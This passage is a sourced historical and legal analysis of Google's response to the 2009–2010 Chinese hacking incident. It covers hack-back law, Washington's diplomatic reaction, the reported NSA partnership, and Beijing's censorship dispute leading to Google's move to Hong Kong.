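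The U.S. Department of Justice offered an alternative in guidance it reissued in 2018. A company that learns where its stolen data is should tell law enforcement immediately, because investigators may be able to use their legal powers to secure it. The company may also contact the administrator of the network holding the data. In 2009 this would have meant calling the server's owner in Taiwan. But an owner working with the intruders can warn them, and even an honest one may destroy evidence by cleaning the machine.

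### Taiwan's law

Google also had to consider Taiwanese law, because the server was in Taiwan. Article 358 of Taiwan's Criminal Code punishes anyone who, without good reason, breaks into another person's computer by using that person's password, defeating its protections or exploiting a flaw. The maximum sentence is three years. If Google got in by any of these means, its defense would have depended largely on whether a Taiwanese court considered pursuing thieves a good reason.

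Under Article 363 of the same code, a prosecution there would have required a complaint from the victim, which the server's owner could not have made without knowing about the entry.

A US decision not to prosecute Google could not have protected it from prosecution in Taiwan. Nuala O'Connor, who co-chaired the task force behind the Center for Cyber and Homeland Security's 2016 study, objected that any promise by the Justice Department not to prosecute had to take better account of other countries' computer crime laws. A legal appendix to the study says an affected country might ask for extradition. Germany has outlawed hacking back, while the study calls Israel's rules comparatively relaxed and cites anecdotal evidence that American firms have hired Israeli ones to get around US restrictions.

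### Why nobody prosecuted Google

The Justice Department has not explained why it brought no case. The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security thinks the lack of an identifiable victim probably contributed. It argues that Google would likely have faced prosecution, a civil suit or regulatory action if it had damaged the network of a known company with business in America or Asia. The explanation is plausible, because without an owner to testify, prosecutors would have struggled even to prove that Google had no permission.

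The government also had little reason to look for such an owner. Google had given it useful intelligence about a major spying campaign, and according to the center, US agencies criticized China and praised the value of Google's investigation. Prosecuting Google would have meant charging a company that was cooperating, and a trial might have exposed what American intelligence knew about the attackers.

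The center reports that the FBI investigated in 2013 whether American banks had disabled servers in Iran that were being used to attack them. No charges followed. As of 2016, the government had not prosecuted any company for measures like Google's, although it continued to warn that it could.

None of this created a legal precedent, which is a court's interpretation of the law that later courts may have to follow. A prosecutor's decision not to bring charges doesn't establish that the conduct was legal. The prosecutor may have had other reasons, such as weak evidence or a sympathetic defendant, and the next prosecutor can decide differently. The center evidently did not consider prosecutors' past restraint enough protection, because it urged the Justice Department to publish a list of defensive measures that the department would not prosecute.

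A smaller company could expect less leniency. Google had skilled engineers, valuable information and an opponent that Washington also wanted to expose. A company that entered a hospital's hijacked server by mistake and crashed it would have none of these advantages, and the hospital would be an obvious victim.

### The bill that would have allowed it

Some members of Congress tried to make this kind of pursuit legal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in 2019, would have added two exceptions to the CFAA. One would have expressly permitted certain technologies for identifying intruders. The other would have protected a victim from prosecution for entering an attacker's computer without authorization if the purpose was to establish who was responsible, disrupt a continuing attack or study the attacker's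 behavior. In most cases the victim would first have had to notify the FBI and get its approval.

Under such a law, Google could have sought permission in December 2009 to do roughly what it reportedly did. The main difference is that the government would have known about the plan beforehand. The FBI could then have checked whether entering the server would interfere with any investigation of its own. But getting approval would have taken time, and Baker had argued that defenders may need to act at short notice, while the attacker is still online.

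The bill might not have covered the server. The exception applied to the attacker's computer, so Google would have needed to know whether the machine belonged to the intruders or to a bystander, and it may have entered the server partly to learn this. Congress also could not have changed the law in Taiwan.

The bill never became law. In 2021, supporters of a more cautious approach proposed that the Department of Homeland Security study whether to let victims respond under federal supervision, but that proposal also failed.

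The wording of the access offense is unchanged in the edition of the U.S. Code issued during the 2025–2026 Congress. In 2023 the Congressional Research Service found that federal courts had not resolved whether victims may hack back, but that most legal authority suggested they may not. The White House memorandum of August 2026 opens a route only for government-vetted companies, and only against foreign criminal groups. A company that did on its own in late 2026 what Google reportedly did in 2009 would therefore most likely be committing a federal crime, though it might well avoid prosecution if it caused no damage and obtained something the government wanted.

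## Google's public accusation and Washington's response

In a post on January 12, 2010, Google wrote that the attack had come from China but did not say the Chinese government had ordered it. Many readers concluded that it had, because Google announced in the same post that it would stop obeying the government's censorship rules. Within hours, the Obama administration asked Beijing for an explanation. Over the following weeks, the administration avoided publicly endorsing Google's accusation, even as American intelligence officials negotiated a partnership with the company.

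### What Google wrote

Google mentioned the Chinese government only once in the post, when it said it would discuss running an unfiltered search engine with the government. It avoided naming a culprit, saying only that the attack was "originating from China" and that "third parties" had got into activists' accounts. It also cited "attempts over the past year to further limit free speech on the web" without saying who had made them. Google even praised China's economic reforms for lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty.

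Google made the accusation implicitly, by combining these complaints. It wrote that the attacks "and the surveillance they have uncovered," together with the new limits on speech, had led it to review its business in China. It would no longer censor results on Google.cn, its Chinese search engine. An attack by ordinary criminals would have given Google no reason to stop obeying Chinese censorship law, so the decision made sense as a response to the attack only if Google held the government at least partly responsible. The targeting of human rights activists also suggested government involvement.

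Commentators noticed that Google had hinted at the Chinese government's involvement without directly accusing it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Google Hacked*, a first reaction, found the announcement's link between hacking and censorship interesting. Carnegie Endowment's *China US Google Is Just the Beginning* (2010) said that Google had "pointed unambiguously to China." CECC's *Chinese Official Calls Chinese Internet Open in Response to Google*, from a US commission that monitors human rights in China, noted that Google had not said the government was responsible. The Carnegie and CECC descriptions are both accurate, because "China" can mean the country or the state. Harris later wrote that Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, had criticized the government in the post for suppressing activists. Drummond wrote no such sentence, though a reader could easily think he had.

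A milder reading is that Google was already unhappy with censorship and the attack merely gave it an occasion to act. A former executive told Helft and Markoff that the company had considered leaving China before. On January 21, Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, described the announcement to financial analysts as three "reasonably separate facts," according to Datamation. He said the attacks were "probably emanating from China," they were "perhaps related or unrelated" to the monitoring of activists, and Google had decided to stop censoring.

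Schmidt's version is weaker than the post on every point. In the post, published nine days earlier, Google said it had evidence that activists' accounts were a primary goal of the attack, and said the attacks had contributed to its decision. The post is the better guide to what Google meant, because Schmidt was by then negotiating with the Chinese government and had good reason to soften the charge.

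Google also linked to further reading on "these kinds of attacks." One link was to a presentation on GhostNet, a China-based spying network that researchers in Toronto had exposed in 2009. Like Google, those researchers had stopped short of accusing the Chinese government. Another was to a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and Google soon added an analysis prepared for the same commission. With these links, Google strengthened its hint without making a claim it could not prove.

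Near the end of the post, Google wrote that its executives in the United States had made the decision without the knowledge or involvement of its employees in China. The statement was presumably meant to protect those employees from the Chinese government, which Google had just embarrassed.

### Why other victims had kept quiet

According to Harris, companies feared that admitting a breach would make investors and customers lose confidence and would attract more hackers. If they named China, they also risked being shut out by Chinese officials from one of the world's fastest-growing markets. Executives had instead spent four years quietly urging the US government to accuse China. US officials wanted firmer proof and worried about relations with Beijing, so neither the government nor the companies spoke publicly.

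Google had less to lose than many of the other companies. *Googling Obama's China policy*, a news report republished by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, put Google's revenue in China at about $100 million a quarter, a small part of its total, and its share of the Chinese search market at around 30 percent. Harris writes that Google risked billions of dollars, but he is counting potential revenue. The Carnegie analyst thought Google would lose relatively little by leaving and would repair a reputation that censorship had damaged. A manufacturer with factories in China would have faced a much harder choice.

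Google spokesman Gabriel Stricker told Helft and Markoff that the company went public partly to alert activists whose accounts might have been compromised. This was useful because Google could not be sure of finding them all. But it had already contacted at least one activist privately in early January, and it could have issued a general warning about phishing without mentioning China or censorship. Principle and commercial calculation probably both played a part.

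Harris argues that the post made it easier for other companies to admit that they had also been hacked, but few victims had come forward by early February. Two days after the post, Symantec and Juniper said only that they were investigating whether they had been attacked, while Northrop Grumman and Yahoo declined to comment, according to NDTV.

### The first days in Washington

Google had shared its findings with the government before it published anything. Harris reports that government analysts were not sure the evidence was strong enough to support a public accusation, and that officials decided to stay silent rather than risk a conflict with China. Google still made its accusation public.

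Deputy Secretary of State James Steinberg learned of the plan at a cocktail party on the evening of January 11, when an aide brought him an urgent message. Google said it had also notified the White House and officials in Congress in advance. Schmidt and other technology executives had dined with Secretary of State Hillary Clinton only days earlier, but a State Department source said the matter did not come up. The government evidently had little time to prepare.

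The post is timed 3:00 p.m., presumably in California, which would be 6:00 p.m. in Washington. A State Department employee circulated the text at 6:11. Nine minutes later Jake Sullivan, an aide to Clinton, passed it on with the note "FYI." His e-mail, *Google to Pull Out of China* (Sullivan, 2015), was made public five years later. Its subject line went further than Google, which had said only that it might have to close Google.cn and its Chinese offices.

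Clinton issued a statement that night, January 12 according to Nextgov's *Clinton queries China about Google's cyberattack allegations* (2010). The Hill printed it in full in *Clinton wants Google explanation from China*. She did not vouch for Google's claims, calling them "allegations" and promising further comment "as the facts become clear." Although Google had not said that the government was responsible, she looked "to the Chinese government for an explanation," which made it answerable for the attack.

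The White House was more hesitant. On January 13 its press secretary, Robert Gibbs, confirmed "conversations and discussions" with Google but would not describe them, according to AFP's *White House backs 'free Internet' in Google-China dispute* (2010). Another spokesman said the intrusion "that Google attributes to China" was troubling and that the government was looking into it. *U.S. Holds Fire in Google-China Feud* (Solomon, Johnson and Dean, 2010) reported that the White House was waiting for China to respond before commenting. Commerce Secretary Gary Locke encouraged China to work with Google and other American companies.

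Others were less cautious. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi commended Google in *Pelosi Statement on Google Announcement on China* (2010) and held it up as an example to businesses and governments. That evening Drummond told a public radio program that the United States needed "to get more involved to put pressure on China to open up." Human rights groups and Republicans had been criticizing President Obama on the same grounds for some time.

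Gibbs moved closer to Google's position on censorship the next day but did not endorse its hacking charge. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Robert Gibbs* (2010), he said the administration supported Google's decision to stop censoring searches. When a reporter asked whether the dispute could damage the wider relationship with China, he returned to the right to a free internet. Most of the briefing concerned the earthquake that had devastated Haiti on the day of Google's post, along with bank bonuses and health care.

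On January 15 the State Department's spokesman, Philip Crowley, promised a diplomatic protest, "a formal demarche in Beijing," probably early the following week, The Irish Times' *US to issue protest over Google* reported. In the White House's *Press Briefing* (2010) that day, Gibbs said that Google had briefed the administration and that "we need to hear now from the Chinese." Six days later the department still only planned to lodge its protest, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL.

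Officials were meanwhile deciding how far to support Google. On January 20 Clinton's adviser on innovation, Alec Ross, said that "the State Department is not the foreign policy arm of Google," as quoted in AFP's *Clinton calls for Chinese probe into Google cyberattacks* (2010). He described the affair as mainly a dispute that Google and more than 30 other private organizations had with the Chinese government. Ross thus distanced Washington from the dispute but named the Chinese government as the other party, which Google had been careful not to do.

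### Clinton's speech on internet freedom

Clinton spoke at the Newseum in Washington on January 21, nine days after the post. She called on China to investigate the intrusions thoroughly and make the results transparent. This went further than her earlier request for an explanation, but it left the inquiry to the government that many people suspected. She also said that countries or individuals behind cyberattacks "should face consequences and international condemnation," but did not mention China in that passage.

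Most of the speech was about censorship. Clinton named China among several countries that restricted the internet, compared electronic barriers to the Berlin Wall, and urged American technology companies to become known for refusing politically motivated censorship. Google praised the speech, according to PBS's *U.S., China Spar Over Internet Freedom*, and American diplomats in China hosted online discussions of it with Chinese bloggers.

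Harris treats Clinton's speech on internet freedom as the start of a harsher American policy that Google had made possible. But *China Pushes Back on Clinton's Internet Speech* (Needle, 2010) calls the speech "long-planned," and Clinton had already mentioned it in her statement on the night of Google's post. The post probably led her to include the passage about the intrusions and drew much of the attention the speech received, but it was not the reason she gave the speech.

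The officials who briefed reporters the next day could not say what consequences attackers would face (Posner and Ross, 2010). Michael Posner, the assistant secretary for human rights, was asked who would impose them and replied that he was not sure he could describe the next step. Ross avoided a question about whether the United States would restrict exports of software that China used for censorship. The two had more to offer on internet freedom, including grants for groups that helped people get around censorship, but those programs did little for a company whose source code had been stolen.

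A spokesman for Obama, Bill Burton, told reporters on January 22 that the president was "troubled" by the breach and wanted answers, according to NDTV's *Obama wants answers from China over Google case*. Crowley said that "a blanket denial that nothing happened" was not particularly helpful, the Mail & Guardian reported. Yet American officials said the dispute was unlikely to harm relations with Beijing. The State Department was concerned that "someone in China" had targeted human rights activists, according to Business Standard.

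At the end of the month, Clinton raised the matter with the Chinese foreign minister in London. According to GigaLaw's *Clinton Voices Censorship Concerns to Chinese* (2010), she brought up restrictions on Google, which again put censorship ahead of hacking.

### A frozen administration or an opening

According to the New York Times article that NDTV carried on January 15, uncertainty about the culprit and fear of confronting China without strong evidence had "frozen" the administration's response. Obama had said nothing in public about the intrusion, and the White House had not publicly demanded a Chinese investigation. A senior official said "we expect the Chinese to explain what happened," but only when pressed.

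Steinberg remembered the episode differently, telling Harris that Google's announcement gave the administration a chance to raise the issue "without having to rely on classified sources or sensitive methods." A government that accuses another of spying must expect demands for proof, and the proof may reveal which communications it intercepts or who its informants are. Google had done its own investigation and published its conclusion, so American diplomats could cite that conclusion and ask Beijing to respond while keeping US intelligence secret.

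These accounts are mostly compatible. The Times was describing the first two or three days, mainly at the White House. "Frozen" is too strong for the State Department, which had asked China for an explanation on the first night, but it fairly describes the administration's unwillingness to say who was responsible. Steinberg was describing only the freedom to discuss Chinese hacking openly. He also spoke after the decision had turned out well for the administration, and officials tend to remember such decisions as less alarming than they seemed at the time.

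Harris goes further than Steinberg, writing that Google let the administration accuse China of espionage without having to make the case itself. But in public, officials mostly attributed the charge to Google and demanded answers. Their doubts about the evidence probably kept them from doing more. It may also have mattered that the earthquake in Haiti occupied the White House that week and that the adviser Obama had chosen in December to coordinate internet security had not yet started work.

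Another company might have received even less support. Google's employees and their families had been the fourth-largest corporate source of donations to Obama's 2008 campaign, according to the report that Consumer Watchdog republished. Schmidt had advised the campaign and sat on a presidential science council, and several former Google officials worked in the administration. One senior official privately likened Google's stance toward China to Winston Churchill's. Because of these ties, Google could reach senior officials before it published its accusation and expect them to take it seriously. The ties do not show that Google bought a favorable response, and the White House's first reaction was cool.

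### The agreement with the National Security Agency

Google had told the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) about the intrusion. The FBI could investigate it as a crime, but the NSA needed Google's permission to help assess the breach. Harris writes that the NSA's top lawyer began drafting an agreement on the day Google published its post.

The lawyer chose a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract that Congress had created to help companies and government laboratories develop new technology together. The government does not pay the company, but it can cover research costs and lend staff and facilities. The company receives exclusive patent rights to whatever the two sides build, and the government may use the information the work produces. Each side can keep the results private, which suited two parties that wanted to exchange sensitive information without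 announcing what it was.

*Google to enlist NSA to help it ward off cyberattacks* (Nakashima, 2010), published in the Washington Post on February 4, revealed that Google and the NSA were negotiating an agreement, not yet final, under which the agency would help Google analyze the attack and improve its defenses. The Daily Beast's *Google Teams With NSA for Cybersecurity* says that Google approached the agency, whereas Harris emphasizes how eager the NSA was to learn what Google knew. Both accounts may be right, since each organization had something the other wanted.

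It is less certain what Google and the NSA exchanged. The Post's unnamed sources, quoted in Truthdig's *Google Calls the Dreaded NSA for Tech Support*, said the NSA would not see users' searches or e-mail and Google would not share proprietary data. Officials later told Harris that Google supplied information about traffic on its networks in return for intelligence about foreign hackers. People familiar with the arrangement also told him that it let the NSA look for weaknesses in Google's hardware and software, but not read users' e-mail.

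The NSA probably could not examine Google's software closely without seeing something proprietary. The terms may have changed between the draft and the final agreement, or the Post's sources may have used "proprietary" in a narrow sense. The accounts agree that the arrangement did not cover the content of e-mail, which the government could already obtain through court orders.

Harris also infers that Google and the NSA built a device or technique for detecting intrusions, which could have fed the agency's own systems for blocking and counterattacking hackers. He relies heavily on an NSA spokeswoman's phrase "tailored solutions." Her statement is poor evidence of what the agency did for Google, because she was speaking "as a general matter" about the agency's commercial partners, and about security for the Defense Department and other national security customers.

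Very little about Google's reported partnership with the NSA is confirmed. Google said on the record that it was "working with the relevant U.S. authorities," but both it and the NSA declined to comment on the partnership. Several accounts make it likely that the two negotiated an agreement, but its reported terms come from anonymous sources who had an interest in reassuring Google's users.

Civil liberties groups were not reassured. In *Cybersecurity is Not Your Gig, NSA!*, German (2010) objected on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union that the NSA is mainly a spy agency. Harris raises a practical concern: the agency collects unknown software flaws on a larger scale than anyone else. It could warn Google about a flaw but might prefer to keep it for spying on others.

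### Sergey Brin's briefing

Shortly after the announcement, according to Harris, the government gave Google's cofounder Sergey Brin a temporary security clearance so he could attend a classified briefing about the attack. There he could learn of the analysts' conclusion that a Chinese military unit had directed the intrusion, which Google's own engineers had been unable to prove. Harris does not identify his source for the account of the clearance.

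The NSA had already been giving executives temporary clearances since 2008, some for a single day, to show them secret intelligence about threats to American business. A telecommunications executive who had attended several of these sessions told Harris that participants signed a pledge not to disclose what they heard, under threat of prison. If Brin signed the same pledge, Google could use the finding to strengthen its defenses and decide on its future in China, but not to support its accusation publicly. Google may therefore have known more about the culprit by February than it could disclose.

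### How private the response still was

Google acted on its own at first. It reportedly entered the Taiwan server before it contacted the government, and it chose to publish when officials would have preferred silence. By February 2010, the State Department had taken the complaint to Beijing, and the NSA was negotiating to help analyze the attack. Prosecutors never brought a case over the server.

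Officials still stressed the role of business. At the briefing on January 22, Ross said the private sector had "a primary role to play" in internet freedom. When a reporter asked whether the American ambassador had gone to the Chinese foreign ministry about Google, Posner would not give details. Treating the dispute as largely private allowed Washington to support Google's demands without having to defend the company's evidence.

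The future of Google.cn remained Google's own problem. On the day of Clinton's speech, Schmidt told analysts that Google was still censoring its search results in China and was talking to the Chinese government about whether it could stay on different terms.

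## How Beijing responded to Google

From January to March 2010, Chinese officials consistently told Google that foreign companies in China must obey Chinese law, which forbids hacking. They refused to compromise on censorship, and within four years Google had lost almost all of its Chinese search business. But the officials described the affair as a commercial dispute, and it did little lasting damage to China's relations with the United States.

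### The first answers

Google's post appeared early on January 13, Beijing time. US Embassy Beijing's *Google Day 2* (2010), a leaked American cable, records how little officials said at first. The commerce ministry promised only to follow the matter closely, and the industry ministry said it did not have enough information to comment. The head of the State Council Information Office, the government's publicity arm, published a statement about state control of the internet that did not directly address Google. Benton Institute's *China Paints Google Issue as Not Political*, a summary of press reporting, says that Google's move had caught officials off guard and that they did not want it to become a referendum on censorship among Chinese liberals and foreign companies.

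That same day, the filters on Google.cn stopped working for several hours. The Information Office asked Google's staff in China whether the company had done this deliberately. Google blamed a technical problem and said it was still filtering, and the office accepted the explanation. This was the earliest contact between the two sides that the embassy reported, and it was about censorship rather than hacking.

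The foreign ministry first responded publicly on January 14. According to US Embassy Beijing's *January 14 MFA Press Briefing* (2010), spokeswoman Jiang Yu said that China's internet was open and that Chinese law prohibited hacking. When a journalist asked whether the government was responsible for the attacks on activists' e-mail, Jiang repeated that hacking was illegal. She avoided a follow-up question about whether government hackers also had to obey the law. Jiang referred questions about an investigation to the "relevant authorities," and when a journalist complained that nobody could identify those authorities, she suggested faxing the questions to her ministry.

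Jiang had not quite denied the charge, since a state can break its own law against hacking. Ten days later, a spokesman for the industry ministry denied it directly in an interview with Xinhua, the state news agency. *Accusation of Chinese government's participation in cyber attack "groundless": ministry* (2010) quotes him rejecting any claim of government involvement, "either in an explicit or inexplicit way." The odd phrase suggests that officials had noticed that Google only implied its accusation.

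The spokesman also called China the world's biggest victim of hacking. He drew on official figures showing that outsiders controlled more than a million Chinese internet addresses and that hackers had tampered with over 42,000 websites in a year. These figures have no bearing on who attacked Google, because a country can be a victim of hacking and also employ hackers.

China Daily's *Google case 'will not derail ties'* (2010) explains that the Chinese government had the industry ministry and the Information Office reply to American criticism because it regarded the case as a technical rather than a diplomatic matter. The foreign ministry did not respond when President Obama asked for an explanation. It addressed the case again on February 23, after investigators had traced some of the attacks to two Chinese schools. According to US Embassy Beijing's *February 23, 2010 MFA Press Briefing*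 (2010), ministry spokesman Qin Gang called reports of this link groundless and accusations of government involvement irresponsible. None of these officials announced the investigation that Secretary of State Clinton had requested.

### Beijing's case against Google

China maintained that Google was defying the law of a country where it had chosen to do business, and that the American government was behind it.

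Xinhua set out the first part of Beijing's argument in a commentary on March 21, which The Next Web's *Chinese Government* (2010) reprinted in full. Xinhua argued that every country bans some material online, such as pornography, incitement to terrorism or calls to overthrow the government, and that deciding what to ban is a sovereign matter. It said Google had profited from the Chinese market for four years and was now threatening to leave unless China changed its rules. Foreign ministry spokesman Ma Zhaoxu had made a shorter version of the argument at a briefing on January 19, which the US commission CECC quotes. He said that foreign companies had to respect Chinese law and that "Google is no exception."

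Jiao Xiang, a columnist for the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, added a charge of hypocrisy. In a translation by Bandurski (2010), he pointed out that Google obscured some satellite images of the United States, and implied that it could show the same respect for China's security as for America's. He thought no ordinary company would challenge the political system of its host country, so "other factors" had to be at work.

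Chinese state media linked the affair to the US government. On January 20 the Financial Times reported that Chinese media were attacking the "White House's Google." People's Daily wrote of "the shadow of the US government" behind the affair, according to Mail & Guardian's *Chinese media scorn US for 'politicising' Google affair* (2010). The Communist Youth League's newspaper claimed that the White House had started an "Internet War" to help the Democrats in that year's congressional elections, according to US Embassy Beijing's *Media Reaction* (2010).

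Taken alone, the legal argument is fairly strong. Google had agreed to filter its results when it opened Google.cn in 2006, and nobody disputed that Chinese law required it. But Google kept to this until March, and had proposed to discuss an unfiltered service with the government. The argument also did not address the hacking. Vice Foreign Minister He Yafei said that foreign companies in difficulty should seek solutions under Chinese law, and offered the government's help. By the ministry's own account, the hacking Google had reported was a crime in China, but the officials who kept citing Chinese law showed no sign of enforcing it against the hackers.

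The charge of American backing was partly right. Washington had publicly supported Google's decision to stop censoring, but the evidence that the two had planned the move together was circumstantial. One embassy contact listed it in US Embassy Beijing's *Secretary's Internet Freedom Speech* (2010): Clinton had dined with technology executives, including Google's, on January 7, people at Google had donated to Obama's campaign, and Clinton had then given a speech on internet freedom. The contact said many Chinese saw an "E-color revolution," a reference to the popular uprisings that had toppled several governments in former Soviet states. Yet Clinton's deputy learned of Google's plan only the evening before the announcement, and American officials would have preferred that Google say nothing. The sequence must have looked suspicious to anyone in Beijing who did not know this.

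The Chinese press is a poor guide to what the public thought. Bandurski noticed that support for Google had virtually disappeared from newspapers and online commentary. A university researcher told the embassy that most outlets only reprinted the foreign ministry's statement on Clinton's speech because anything else was risky. The researcher thought many people disliked censorship but also resented lectures from American officials. Xinhua may also have adjusted its tone for different readers. In *China's two faces*, Wu (2010) found fairly unbiased stories about Google on the agency's English website and "a totally different story" on the Chinese one.

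### The reply to Clinton

China's tone hardened after Clinton's speech of January 21. Hours before it, He Yafei had said that linking Google to relations between the two governments would be "an over-interpretation" (Zhang and Cheng, 2010, *Google case 'not linked to Sino-US ties'*). The morning after the speech, an official on the foreign ministry's American desk told an embassy officer that the ministry was "very happy" that Clinton had not mentioned specific Chinese cases or individuals.

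Within hours the Chinese Foreign Ministry published a much harsher statement, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Ma Zhaoxu's Remarks on China-related Speech* (2010). Ma said that China "resolutely" opposed remarks that contradicted the facts and harmed relations, and urged the United States to stop using internet freedom as an excuse to attack China. The embassy inferred from the contrast that someone higher up had ordered the statement. But the statement does not mention Google, and it ends by asking for dialogue and the proper handling of differences.

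Censors kept Clinton's speech from most Chinese readers. By January 24, people in China needed software that bypassed the government's filters to open American websites that carried the transcript. The ministry also summoned Swedish diplomats and protested their foreign minister's public support for Clinton, according to *Google Update* (2010), a January 29 cable from the US Embassy in Beijing.

### The talks and the move to Hong Kong

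Chinese officials gave conflicting accounts of whether they were negotiating with Google. On January 28, a commerce ministry official told visiting Americans that Google should stop telling the media about negotiations, because there were none. Earlier that week, a foreign ministry official had said China hoped a meeting in Davos, where political and business leaders gather every January, would settle everything "in an extremely low-key and quiet manner." The Information Office later said the government had met Google twice, on January 29 and February 25, both times at the company's request. The commerce official may have been right on the day he spoke, or may not have known what other departments were arranging.

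Google wanted to run an unfiltered search engine, which Chinese law did not allow, so there was little to negotiate. According to the Information Office, officials told Google that it was welcome to stay if it followed the law, and that leaving would be "its own affair."

At about 3 a.m. Beijing time on March 23, Google announced that it had stopped filtering search results and was sending visitors from Google.cn to its Hong Kong site. Hong Kong is part of China but had its own legal system, and mainland censorship rules did not apply there, so Google could offer unfiltered results in Chinese without running an unfiltered service on the mainland.

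Users in mainland China gained less than the announcement suggested, because the government was now doing the censoring that Google had done for it. Their searches now crossed the Great Firewall, the system the Chinese government uses to block foreign websites and pages containing banned terms. The firewall was still working that day, according to Mail & Guardian's *China slams Google's bid to defy censors* (2010), and Global Issues' *US-CHINA* (2010) mentions reports of censored Google results from the same day.

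The Information Office reacted about two hours after the announcement. In Xinhua's *China says Google breaks promise, totally wrong to stop censoring* (2010), an official accused Google of violating a "written promise" it had made on entering the market and of "blaming China in insinuation" for the hacking. "Insinuation" was a fair description of Google's January post, which did not directly accuse the government. Xinhua's reporter, however, wrote that Google had said the hackers had the Chinese government's support.

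Three months later, officials told Google that they would not renew its licence to operate a website in China if it kept automatically redirecting visitors to its Hong Kong site. The licence was due to expire on June 30. Google replaced the redirect with a page on Google.cn that linked to the Hong Kong site, so users had to click once to get there. On July 9 it announced that the government had renewed the licence. Google had not gone back to filtering, and the government could say that nobody was running an unfiltered search engine at a mainland address. The government could have let the licence lapse if it had wanted Google gone that summer.

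### What Google lost and what it kept

Just before the announcement, Google had 33 percent of the Chinese search market and its Chinese rival Baidu had 63 percent, according to figures from the consulting firm iResearch cited in CRN's *China Seeks To Limit Political Damage From Dispute With Google*. Google's share had fallen to 1.7 percent by November 2013 and was 3.8 percent in July 2020. These estimates may come from different methods, but the fall is far too large for that to explain.

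Censorship at the border probably drove much of the decline. Google sometimes failed to load, which was a nuisance even to people who never looked up anything political, while Baidu worked reliably. Some users might have left anyway, since Baidu was already almost twice as large.

Google's immediate loss was modest, because little of its revenue had come from China. The future loss was harder to measure, but China already had 384 million internet users. The dispute also affected more than search. In January, Google postponed the launch of two mobile phones designed for its Chinese services (Associated Press, 2010).

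Google stayed in China. *China media accuse Google of violating promises* (Olesen, 2010) reported that it would keep its other operations there, including research and advertising sales. Several of the embassy's contacts had predicted in January that Google would give up its Chinese search engine, because it could not publicly back down, but would stay in such a large market in some form.

The Chinese government, which had blocked YouTube before the dispute, restricted Google's services further over the next few years. In mid-2014, around the 25th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings, it blocked nearly all of them, and by the end of that year it had also blocked the remaining ways to reach Gmail. One of the embassy's contacts had forecast interruptions to Gmail and a possible block on Google.com within two days of Google's post. But these measures are weak evidence that the government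 was retaliating for Google's actions in 2010. It also blocked Facebook and Twitter, which had never accused it of hacking them, and it was unlikely to tolerate a popular uncensored search engine indefinitely.

Google later considered returning to China with Dragonfly, a search engine designed to comply with Chinese censorship. The White House, which had supported Google's 2010 decision to stop censoring its search results, opposed the project. Fleishman (2018), in *White House to Google*, reported that Vice President Mike Pence had told the company to stop developing it. Google said in 2019 that it had ended the project.

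### What angered Beijing

Google had refused to censor, implied in public that the Chinese government was hacking it, and reportedly entered a server in Taiwan. China might have resented any of these, but the refusal to censor seems to have mattered most by a wide margin.

Chinese officials' concrete demands all concerned censorship. The Information Office first asked Google about its filters, officials required the company to obey Chinese law if it wanted to stay, and the licence dispute was over the automatic redirect. No official is on record as having asked Google to withdraw its hacking accusation in return for being allowed to stay.

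Private comments also suggest that Google's challenge to censorship troubled Beijing more than the hacking allegations did. Public statements alone are weaker evidence of this, because officials may have preferred to talk about censorship, where they had a law to cite, than about hacking, where they could only offer a denial. In US Embassy Beijing's *Google Update* (2010), a cable of January 26, a contact said that Google had created a dilemma for the government by challenging the limits on internet content, "not because of the cyber-security aspect." The contact added that a demand for uncensored results was hard to present as an attack on China, and that the dispute had made Google attractive to Chinese users, "like the forbidden fruit."

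Google was also under Chinese pressure over content before it accused anyone. Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin* summarizes leaked documents suggesting that the party's propaganda chief, Li Changchun, had searched for his own name on Google's international site, and that pressure on the company increased afterward. Three state-run firms received orders to stop doing business with it. NDTV reported that Google had been complaining of Chinese pressure to keep users from reaching its uncensored American site. The story about Li is secondhand, but the pressure is well supported, and it began too early to be a response to Google's accusation.

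Google's hacking accusation still hurt Beijing. Officials called it groundless, irresponsible and an attempt to "denigrate China," and Xinhua's March commentary listed it ahead of the censorship dispute. The accusation also made Google's demand to end censorship look worse. According to US Embassy Beijing's *Media Reaction* (2010), Global Times, a nationalist newspaper run by People's Daily, wrote on January 15 that China was surprised by how quickly Google went from complaining about an attack to demanding an end to censorship. The newspaper argued that the incident was of a completely different nature if Google wanted to influence Chinese politics.

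Chinese officials did not mention the server in their published statements of January 14, 21, 22 and 25, February 23 or March 23. The first omission is uninformative because the foreign ministry gave that statement before the New York Times published the story, but the other statements came after newspapers abroad had reported it. Chinese officials could have protested privately.

Beijing's silence is surprising because the story would have been useful to it. In late January, the industry ministry was presenting China as the victim of foreign hackers, and an American company had reportedly just taken over a computer in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Officials may have kept quiet because a complaint would have drawn attention to what Google found on the machine. Complaining on Taiwan's behalf might also have been awkward, since Beijing does not govern the island and the computer's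 owner may well have been a Taiwanese company. Or perhaps officials did not care about someone else's hijacked computer. The public evidence shows no diplomatic consequences for Google from entering the server.

### The effect on relations with Washington

The dispute reached the top of both governments but had few traceable consequences. A contact told the embassy that the Politburo Standing Committee, China's highest leadership body, had discussed internet freedom several times after Google's announcement. The contact said its members agreed that the subject had replaced traditional human rights issues as a "battleground" with the United States, and that President Hu Jintao gave general guidance that the issue should not cause major disruptions to the relationship. This is one person's secondhand account, but it fits what Chinese officials then did.

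The clearest signs of possible retaliation were minor. In the last week of January, China postponed two meetings on information technology scheduled for February in Washington, saying that key officials were no longer available. American diplomats in Shanghai also found that many meetings on intellectual property had been cancelled. The embassy could not tell whether any of this was connected with Google.

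China reacted much more strongly to two other disputes that winter, over the US approval of arms sales to Taiwan and Obama's meeting with the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader. At the briefing on February 23, Qin demanded that Washington "undo the damage" from both and confirmed that China would impose sanctions on the American companies involved in the sales. On Google he only repeated the denial. The Carnegie Endowment analyst had expected a hard year mainly because of such disputes. A Chinese specialist quoted in US Embassy Beijing's *Media Reaction* (2010) dated the downturn in relations to the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009, before Google had said anything.

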